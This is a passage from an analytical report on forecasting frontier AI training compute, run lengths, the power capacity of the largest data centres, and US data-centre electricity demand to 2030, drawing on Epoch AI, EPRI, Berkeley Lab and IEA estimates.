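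T × e^(−rT)

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Any longer run would lose to one that started later and finished on the same day.

Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve 3x a year and that chips deliver 1.35x as much performance per dollar each year. This makes r the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median. The 90% interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because progress in methods is hard to measure. If methods improved 2x a year, the best length would be about 12 months, and at 6x it would be under 6 months.

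The length of frontier language model training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that growth continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, gives March 2029. It assumes that runs will not exceed one year, rather than calculating the best length. If run length grows 1.4x a year, going from 8.6 months to 12 takes almost exactly one year, so the higher limit explains only about half of the 22-month difference between the dates.

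The rest of the gap between the two dates comes from differences in method and data. The May 2027 date comes from a line fitted to the lengths of 38 runs. For the later date, Epoch AI found where two lines meet, one fitted to the compute of frontier models and the other to the compute that 19 of them could have reached if their hardware had run for a full year. Working backwards from the two dates implies that typical runs at the start of 2025 lasted about four months in one analysis and a little over two in the other. Epoch AI also gives two intervals for the later date, 2026 to 2036 in the overview and February 2028 to November 2030 in the details.

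Both dates are rough guides to when growth in run length will fade. Most of the recent frontier runs with known lengths lasted around 100 days, and the longest that EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. Companies that release a new model every few months may stop lengthening their runs well before they reach nine months. EPRI's forecast assumes a gradual slowdown, and at its middle growth rate of 15% a year, a 100-day run would grow to 200 days by 2030.

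In the one-year analysis's sample, compute grew 4.8x a year, but it would have grown only 3.2x a year if every run had been the same length. A forecaster who expects developers to keep building at the old pace should therefore lower the compute trend once runs reach the length limit, but leave the power trend unchanged.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3x a year, near the bottom of the 2.2x to 2.9x forecast for the largest run. Construction shows no sign yet of the faster growth that the simulation's median would require, though sites and runs can grow at different rates.

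The record for computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3x a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.43, which suggests efficiency improved by 43% a year, close to the 40% measured for leading chips. The match is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI calculates the computing capacity of most sites from their power capacity and the efficiency of typical chips. The 3.3x estimate is also based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI added random errors to the data and refitted the line 1,000 times, the middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x.

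The record for IT power, the capacity for computing equipment excluding cooling, changed hands twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 held it with an estimated 946 MW. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, took the lead on 19 October, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the site's figure from 910 to 1,037 MW. By late November, Colossus 2 led again in Epoch AI's main dataset, at 1,246 MW.

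These rankings are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, and the gap between the two sites was only 10% in early November.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that no site would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That has held so far. In late November, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, and the next largest site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, had 1.019 million. Colossus 2 had kept growing past the 1.1 million that Epoch AI expected it to reach in July. Its November capacity is almost exactly on the 3.3x trend line and close to the 1.4 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast for the site.

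The next part of the June forecast looks less likely to hold. Epoch AI expected the record to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when two very large sites were due to open. On 30 October it cut its projection for one of them, QTS Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. The trend line reaches about 4.5 million in November 2027.

Planned power capacity is also below the trend. Doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW would take the record past 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is planned at 2.26 GW.

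### Why a site's capacity is not a run's power draw

Comparing these sites with the EPRI forecast requires adding cooling and other overhead to their IT power. Epoch AI's standard multiplier for companies other than the largest cloud providers is 1.4, which raises Colossus 2's 1,246 MW to about 1.7 GW for the whole facility. Actual consumption is lower because data centres typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity.

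A single training run rarely uses all of a site this large. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI and Reflection as users. Developers also use large sites for experiments and serving customers. EPRI notes that companies may build more than they need for training to keep the option of a larger run.

Public power figures for actual training runs are far lower than those for sites. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's model database, puts the record as of August 2026 at "over one hundred megawatts". That is about twenty times GPT-3's draw in 2020, or growth of roughly 1.6x a year. The true rate is probably higher, because developers have not published enough about many recent models for anyone to estimate their power draw.

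The identity can fill such a gap approximately. GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.5 times as much as Grok 3. Suppose OpenAI also trained it for 120 days, on Nvidia B200 chips, which are 62% more efficient than H100s. The power draw would be

150 × 2.5 / 1.62 = 230 MW.

If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers and got the full benefit, the estimated draw would be about 115 MW. The EPRI forecast for September 2026 is roughly 300 to 470 MW. Astra's estimated draw is below that range, but a threefold error in the compute estimate could move it into or above the range. At 230 MW, the run would have used less than a seventh of the power capacity that Colossus 2 had two months later.

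A training run can also be larger than any single site. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. The clusters have to exchange updates frequently, so developers need fast connections between them, and training loses some efficiency over long distances. If compute stays on trend, developers may have to split the largest runs this way. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in late 2027 could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the revised figure for Cedar Rapids.

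Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the power that the utility at each site must supply. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. If the power were divided equally, each site would need about 830 MW, roughly half of Colossus 2's estimated capacity in November 2026.

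## Moving from the largest run to total electricity demand

Planners of a country's power stations need a forecast of total electricity demand, not of the largest run's demand. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024. Forecasts for 2030 range from 380 TWh to more than 840 TWh, and some past forecasts were far too high while others were far too low.

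### What the total includes

Most data-centre electricity goes to ordinary computing. Even the AI share includes experiments, smaller models and inference (running trained models for users). In 2024, only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centres contained AI chips, and cooling and power losses took 31% of the electricity.

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts AI at 15% to 25% of data-centre electricity. Smith and colleagues use an estimate from the market research firm Omdia that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024. Multiplying these shares puts all AI training at roughly 5% to 9% of data-centre electricity. The largest run is a small part of that, so a forecaster can't apply the run's growth rate to the whole industry.

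The split of AI power between training and inference is uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share will fall to about 20% by 2030. According to the 2025 white paper from EPRI and Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference. Many other companies run AI models without training any, which may explain why Smith and colleagues assume a smaller share for training.

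This split affects total demand because training keeps servers busier. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its maximum computing work that the server does over a year. They assume 80% for training but only 20% for inference in 2030, because operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws its full rated power, a training server averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of the rating, and an inference server averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. Moving a server from training to inference more than halves its electricity use.

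National totals also help check forecasts for a single run. In the main 2030 scenario from Smith and colleagues, AI servers use 55% of 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh. They assume a fifth of that goes to training, which is 71 TWh, or about 81 TWh with cooling and other overhead. A run at the top of the 4 to 16 GW forecast would use 77 TWh if it drew full power for 200 days, leaving only about 4 TWh for all other training runs in the country. If the total is about right, either 16 GW is too high or training will keep a larger share of AI power than Smith and colleagues assume.

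Total demand also doesn't fall when a training run ends. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so developers move them to other work.

### Forecasts that left out efficiency

In May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. It estimated that creating, packaging, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took the energy in about a pound of coal (reproduced in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills and Lovins 1999). The article was based on a paper Huber and Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, a group with coal-industry funding. According to RMI, the energy research group that published the exchange, the paper estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and forecast 50% by 2008.

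Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab reviewed Mills's calculations and replaced several assumptions with measured data. They estimated the internet's electricity use at about an eighth of Mills's figure. Mills had also claimed that the whole digital economy used 13% of US electricity. Koomey's figure for all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, was about 3%, according to *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, a Berkeley Lab page. Koomey added that the alleged surge did not appear in data on individual types of equipment or in national electricity statistics (Berkeley Lab, 2001).

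Much of the error was in the starting point. Growing from 8% to 50% multiplies the internet's share of the country's electricity by 6.25. If the share started at about 1%, Koomey's lower estimate, the same growth would bring it to roughly 6% in 2008 rather than 50%. The claim persisted anyway, and when a writer for *American Scientist* tried to find the source of the 8% figure, every source led back to Huber and Mills.

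Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a more careful attempt in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They projected data traffic to 2030 and assumed that the electricity needed per unit of traffic would fall at different rates. In 2030, communication technology would use 8% of the world's electricity in their best case, 21% in the expected case and 51% in the worst. For data centres alone, the three cases came to roughly 1,100, 3,000 and 7,900 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030, which is below even the best case, although the 2015 scenarios did not include the AI boom.

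*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) showed that such projections had missed large gains in efficiency. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose about 6.5-fold, while their electricity use rose only about 6%, to 205 TWh. If electricity use had grown as fast as computing, it would have been around 1,260 TWh in 2018.

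Efficiency gains accounted for the difference. Processors did more work per watt, and servers drew less power when idle. Software let operators run several jobs on a machine that had previously run one, so they needed fewer machines. Companies also moved work from small server rooms to large data centres with much better cooling.

Computing grew 26% a year and the electricity needed per unit of computing fell 20% a year, so the two nearly cancelled out. Forecasts of total electricity use are very sensitive to small errors in either rate. If electricity per unit had fallen 15% a year instead of 20%, total use would have risen 77% over the eight years instead of 6%.

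### When flat demand ended

Forecasters who had learned from these mistakes then predicted too little growth. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report to Congress projected that US data-centre demand would stay almost flat, at about 73 TWh in 2020. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison of the lab's studies, now treats this as the report's best-known prediction. A flat forecast is also a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with a growth factor of about 1. It matched the trend in overall US electricity demand, which barely grew for 15 years, then rose 2.1% a year for the next five, according to an account of US government projections in Utility Dive.

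Masanet and colleagues had been more cautious. They thought efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of computing, but they did not think demand would stay flat indefinitely.

The next Berkeley Lab study, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that data center demand had tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. For 2028 it gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12% of the national total. Smith and colleagues attribute the increase between 2018 and 2024 to conventional servers as well as AI ones.

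EPRI and Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3x a year and their efficiency 1.4x, so their power needs grow about 1.64x a year. Data centre efficiency improved more slowly in the 2010s, by about 25% a year, but computing was growing only 26% a year.

Some of the earlier gains are also hard to repeat. Moving work out of an inefficient server room saves a lot of cooling energy, but only once. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres serving AI equipment use 1.145 times as much electricity as the computing equipment alone, and that this ratio will fall only to 1.136 by 2030.

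Cheaper AI has also encouraged people to use it for more demanding work. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data-centre electricity. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, so a forecaster who counted only the efficiency gains would repeat the error of 2016.

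### Three ways to forecast 2030

Forecasters can estimate how much electricity US data centres will use in 2030 by extending past growth, counting the chips that manufacturers expect to ship, or counting the data centres that developers have announced.

Demand grew 13% a year from 2014 to 2023. At that rate, 192 TWh in 2024 would become about 400 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate much faster growth since then, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Extending the 2025 rate gives about 630 TWh in 2030, and extending the 2026 rate gives about 840. As with training compute, the forecast depends heavily on which years are used. It will be too low if they include the flat years and the AI boom continues, or too high if they cover only the boom and it fades.

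Extrapolating spending instead of electricity has the same problem. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected investment from past trends and converted it into chips and then into power. In its most aggressive scenario, generative AI alone would need 84 GW in the United States in 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024, or growth of 66% a year. CSIS also modelled booms that ended after two or five years, which is a sensible way to handle a trend with no natural end date.

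Smith and colleagues estimated demand by counting chips. They took shipment figures from the research firm IDC, worked out how many servers would still be running each year, and multiplied by average power. They then added storage, networking and cooling. Their main estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity. The total is 521 TWh if all the low assumptions apply and 843 TWh if all the high ones do.

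Chip counts are most reliable for the next year or two, because customers place orders only six months to two years ahead. Beyond that, they are forecasts too. IDC recently cut its 2030 forecast for shipments of some AI chips by as much as half, while raising its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. A forecaster who multiplied the old number of chips by the power draw of the new ones would badly overestimate electricity demand.

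Other biases also push the estimate up. IDC has only global figures for chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, so Smith and colleagues assume that all of them go to US data centres. They also don't model shortages of grid power, which could leave chips waiting for a connection. But the estimate may understate AI servers' idle power, which industry experts told them could be higher than laboratory measurements suggest. Raising both idle power and utilisation for inference from 20% to 30% increases the 2030 total to 782 TWh, with no change in the number of chips.

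Counting announced projects gives planners a location for each new load, which the other methods can't provide. EPRI sorted US projects by how far along they were and assumed different completion rates.

| EPRI scenario | Projects operating by 2030 | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Most of those under construction, 25% in advanced planning | 9% |
| Medium | All under construction, 75% in advanced planning, 10% in early planning | 13% |
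| High | All under construction or in advanced planning, 30% in early planning | 17% |

These scenarios run from 380 to 790 TWh, compared with EPRI's estimate of 177 to 192 TWh for 2024. EPRI raised its 2024 projections by about 60%, mainly because developers announced and started so many projects in the 18 months before the update. The 2024 projections ranged from 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030 (S&P Global, 2024). That year's "higher-growth" scenario reached 403 TWh (Energy Central), slightly above EPRI's new low scenario.

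A list of announcements can easily overstate demand. Developers often don't know which utility can connect them soonest, so they may ask several and build in only one place. If a developer requests 500 MW from each of three utilities for the same data centre, the three forecasts together include 1,500 MW, at least 1,000 MW of which will never exist. Each utility's records look correct on their own, so finding the duplicates requires comparing records across regions. Requests for real projects can also be too large. The IEA notes that developers often request bigger grid connections than their data centres need at first, then add servers gradually. EPRI warns planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline, not as a forecast of peak demand.

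Project lists can also be too short because they omit projects that developers have not yet announced. The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) raised its project-based forecast of US data-centre capacity by 52% for 2030 and by 83% for 2035 in a single update, according to Utility Dive. The larger revision for 2035 is what one would expect if many projects for that year were still missing. Duplicates and missing projects bias forecasts in opposite directions, but the errors may not cancel out.

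| Method | Forecast | US data-centre electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 13% a year, the 2014 to 2023 average | 400 TWh |
| Past growth | 29% a year, the estimate for 2026 | 840 TWh |
| Chips shipped | IEA, early 2025 | about 430 TWh |
| Chips shipped | Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 649 TWh (521 to 843) |
| Announced projects | EPRI, 2026 | 380 to 790 TWh |

The choice of method matters less than this debate might suggest, because each method can produce a forecast near 400 TWh or well above 600 TWh. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, and attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh to assumptions about chip shipments. An up-to-date forecast made with any of these methods is probably better than an old forecast made with the best method.

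Agreement between methods can also be misleading. EPRI and Epoch AI compared four ways of projecting AI's share of the load, based on installed chips, chip production and two paths for company spending. Their estimates of US AI capacity in 2030 ranged from 30 to 70 GW, which they described as broadly similar. But all four methods used the same starting figure of 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide and the same assumption that the United States would have half of the 2030 total, so an error in the starting figure would affect all four estimates.

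Chip counts and projects under construction are the best evidence for planning up to about 2028, because companies have already paid for the chips and the construction. Smith (2025), presenting the earlier Berkeley Lab report at a conference, called forecasts beyond three to four years much more speculative.

### Converting gigawatts into terawatt-hours

Developers announce data centres in gigawatts, but electricity statistics are in terawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so

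electricity in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × utilisation

where utilisation now means average power divided by capacity, a different ratio from the one for a server's computing work.

BNEF's project-based forecast for 2030 is 118 GW. Its other forecast, which uses expected chip deliveries, differs by 42 GW, which would put it at 160 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators keep a large reserve for failures and maintenance. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed 70% in one of their conversions for AI servers. For the 118 GW forecast, the two rates give

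118 × 8.76 × 0.50 = 517 TWh

118 × 8.76 × 0.70 = 724 TWh.

| BNEF forecast for 2030 | At 50% utilisation | At 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Announced projects, 118 GW | 517 TWh | 724 TWh |
| Chip deliveries, 160 GW | 701 TWh | 981 TWh |

The highest result is almost twice the lowest. Utilisation accounts for slightly more of that spread than the 42 GW difference between the forecasts, although the difference between forecasts gets more attention.

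Recent data can narrow the range. BNEF counted 47 GW of US capacity at the end of 2025, which would use 412 TWh a year at full power. Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2025 comes to 234 TWh, or 57% of that. The true utilization rate was probably somewhat higher, because some of the 47 GW opened during the year. At 57% of full power, BNEF's two capacity forecasts imply about 590 and 800 TWh a year.

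Gigawatt figures can also be hard to compare because some refer to average power and others to grid connection capacity. EPRI (2026) gives its high scenario as 94 GW in a slide presentation, while Smith and colleagues convert their 649 TWh into 148 GW. EPRI's scenario corresponds to 790 TWh, or about 90 GW averaged over a year, so its 94 GW is close to average power. The 148 GW is grid connection capacity, assuming 50% utilisation. Comparing only the gigawatts would therefore make demand in EPRI's scenario look lower, when it is higher.

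### Where demand stood in 2025 and 2026

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. That was 17% more than in 2024 and in line with the agency's projection. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reported that total electricity demand grew 3%, and that industry, appliances and commercial buildings still contributed more of the increase than data centres did.

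The IEA raised its projection for 2030 only slightly, from 950 TWh earlier in 2026 to about 1,000 TWh in November's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The IEA thinks that shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that demand could be higher after 2030.

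US demand has been harder to pin down. The 234 TWh figure for 2025 comes from a model, and the shipment data behind it cover only the first three quarters of the year. The IEA has put the US share of world data-centre electricity at 45%, which would put US demand at about 218 TWh. Both figures are above the roughly 200 TWh that EPRI's highest scenario from 2024 implied for 2025, though part of the gap comes from EPRI's lower estimate for 2023. BNEF counted 47 GW of capacity, 16% more than it had forecast, and 8.9 GW in Texas, where it had forecast 7.4 GW. The main problem with BNEF's project count for 2025 was therefore underestimation, despite the concern about duplicate requests.

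No full-year measurement for 2026 exists yet. Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply about 302 TWh for the United States in 2026. Worldwide, steady growth from the IEA's 2025 figure to 950 TWh in 2030 would give 555 TWh in 2026, close to the expected total of 565 TWh that IANS reported. Growth from 2025 to 2026 is 14% on the IEA's figures and 26% on IANS's, because IANS starts from a lower figure for 2025.

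## Checking the line against money, chips and time

For training compute to grow 5x in a year, a developer has to pay for more computing power, manufacturers have to supply the chips, and builders have to finish the data centres in time. Forecasters can estimate the limits on spending, chip supply and construction speed, then check whether the extrapolated line exceeds any of them.

### Why compute kept growing

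Defenders of the line argue that growth funds further growth. Larger runs produced better models, which attracted customers and investors, and developers spent the money on still larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress".

So far, revenue and capital spending have kept up with the trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

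Training compute also kept growing after developers moved to reinforcement learning, despite the temporary dip with GPT-5. When developers find a better method, they usually have a reason to try it at a larger scale.

This explains why compute has kept growing, but not why it should grow 5x a year rather than 3x. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in a year when most of its new models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so commercial success doesn't always require a record-size training run.

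### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI separated the growth of the top 10 runs since 2018 into three parts and fitted a log-linear trend to each.

| Source of growth | Growth factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

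The three factors multiply to only 3.65x, because developers disclosed different details for different models. For models with all three figures, Epoch AI got 4.27x. In a five-year forecast, growth of 3.65x a year gives a 650-fold increase, while 4.17x a year gives a 1,260-fold increase.

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the combined growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for the rest. In the top 5, the median share from more chips is higher, at 48%.

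Run length is the least likely of the three to keep growing, since developers gain little from runs longer than about nine months. Without the increase in run length, past growth would have been 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4x a year.

Chips should keep getting faster, though in steps, as each new generation arrives. The gains from shorter number formats will eventually run out.

If training runs stop getting longer and chips keep improving by 1.41x a year, developers will need 5/1.41 = 3.5x as many chips each year to stay on the 5x line. That is about twice the past growth factor of 1.69x.

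### The 2024 feasibility study

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* tested whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, when the largest runs would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The proportional increase in compute from GPT-4 to such a run would be about as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

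| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch AI projected 30 GW of AI data centres in the United States by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would control a third of that and could devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW.

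The data estimate starts from about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, some 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Developers usually enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. Images and video could add more. The estimate excludes text written by AI models. Training on such text might remove the limit but could double the compute needed.

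Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. Training goes through the data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass forward and back through every layer of the model. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer, and a training run of fixed duration has time for fewer batches.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that the tightest constraint would be power, followed by chips. It expected the cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and did not predict that anyone would build it.

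Chip supply has since grown roughly as the study assumed. The study allowed for 30% to 100% more chips each year, each 44% faster than the previous year's, so the computing power produced would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5x a year. The study also identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the limits on production, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms that these were the bottlenecks in 2025.

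The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need a total near 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total sold will pass 100 million in 2027.

Power looks less restrictive too. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 GW in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would exceed the 2024 study's estimate of 8 GW available to the largest training run in 2030, although OpenAI needs much of its capacity to serve customers.

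The study's estimate of the run's power demand may be too low. Epoch AI got about 6 GW by assuming that runs would be three times as long by 2030. If runs stay at their 2024 length, the same calculation gives about 17 GW.

### What a frontier run costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the training cost of 45 models that ranked in the top 10 at their release. They counted the value the chips lost during each run, plus electricity. Costs rose 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

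GPT-4 cost $40 million on this measure, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million. Developers can reuse the chips, so the smaller figure is a better estimate of what a model costs, while the hardware bill better indicates who can afford to start. Electricity was only 2% to 6% of the total cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. High electricity prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop a developer, though a power shortage could.

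Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023, a training run in 2030 would cost $18 billion. At 3.5x, it would cost about $260 billion, more than five times what OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing in 2026.

Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gave an early warning about cost. It examined OpenAI's early estimate that compute was doubling every three and a half months. Carey argued that the largest experiments would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, so the trend would have to end between about 2022 and 2028. The date depended on how much anyone was willing to spend and how quickly computing became cheaper.

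Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser also questioned whether training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months in *AI and Compute* (2022). The obstacles they named were cost, the supply of chips, and the engineering needed to make so many chips work together. They expected that developers could not rely on compute alone for another decade of progress.

That trend could not last. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5x a year. Even if computing gets 1.4x cheaper each year, the cost of a training run still rises about 8x a year. A run that cost $5 million in 2020 would then cost as much as the entire US economy produces in a year by about the end of 2027. If costs rose 3.5x a year instead, the run would reach that level around 2033. The warnings were about a much steeper line than today's, but the objection applies to any line on which costs grow faster than the economy.

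### Longer lead times

Developers also need time to turn money into working chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long this takes at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
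| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to scale up in stages and check the returns after each one. As projects take longer, those returns arrive later, and so does the next round of funding.

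Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it lets the extra time accumulate. It is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, since its closing discussion implies eight months per step rather than a year.

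Some projects have moved faster than expected. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. The same post gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, at more than 1.5 GW. By November 2026, however, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Lead times are a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't reliably show which year that will happen.

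The effect should also reach training runs later than it reaches a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought the compute used in training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years if labs devoted a larger share of their chips to these runs.

### When one run would need too many of the world's chips

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

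If sales grow at a steady 2.5x a year, the total stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate. A run on a steeper line takes a rising share of the stock:

share after t years = s₀ × (growth factor of the run / growth factor of the stock)ᵗ

where s₀ is the share at the start. GPT-6 Astra is a convenient starting point. If OpenAI trained it for 120 days at 40% utilisation, about 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed the equivalent of 240,000 H100s. Around 30 million were probably operating worldwide in mid-2026, so the run used about 0.8% of them.

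In the 2024 study, the largest company has a third of AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run. These figures suggest that a single run could use at most about 26% of all AI capacity. The table shows when a run would reach that limit if runs stay the same length.

| Growth of the run | Growth of the chip stock | Starting share | Run reaches 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.5x | 0.8% | Mid-2031 |
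| 4x | 2.5x | 0.8% | Late 2033 |
| 5x | 3x | 0.8% | Early 2033 |
| 5x | 2x | 0.8% | Spring 2030 |
| 5x | 2.5x | 2.4% | Late 2029 |

In the first row, the run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year, so a year after reaching 26% it would be more than half. If runs lengthen from 120 days to 8.6 months, the date in that row comes just over a year later. The last row gives the result if Astra used three times as much compute as estimated.

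Chip supply therefore doesn't rule out 5x growth continuing until 2030, but growth can't continue at current rates until 2035. On the first row's assumptions, by the middle of 2033 the run would need more chips than would exist.

### How much room the laboratories have

The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than chip production for a while because they started with a modest share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

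According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, and Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. If spending kept growing at those rates for two more years, the two companies would together spend about $1.1 trillion a year. Their revenue would have to grow nearly as fast, or investors would have to cover a very large shortfall.

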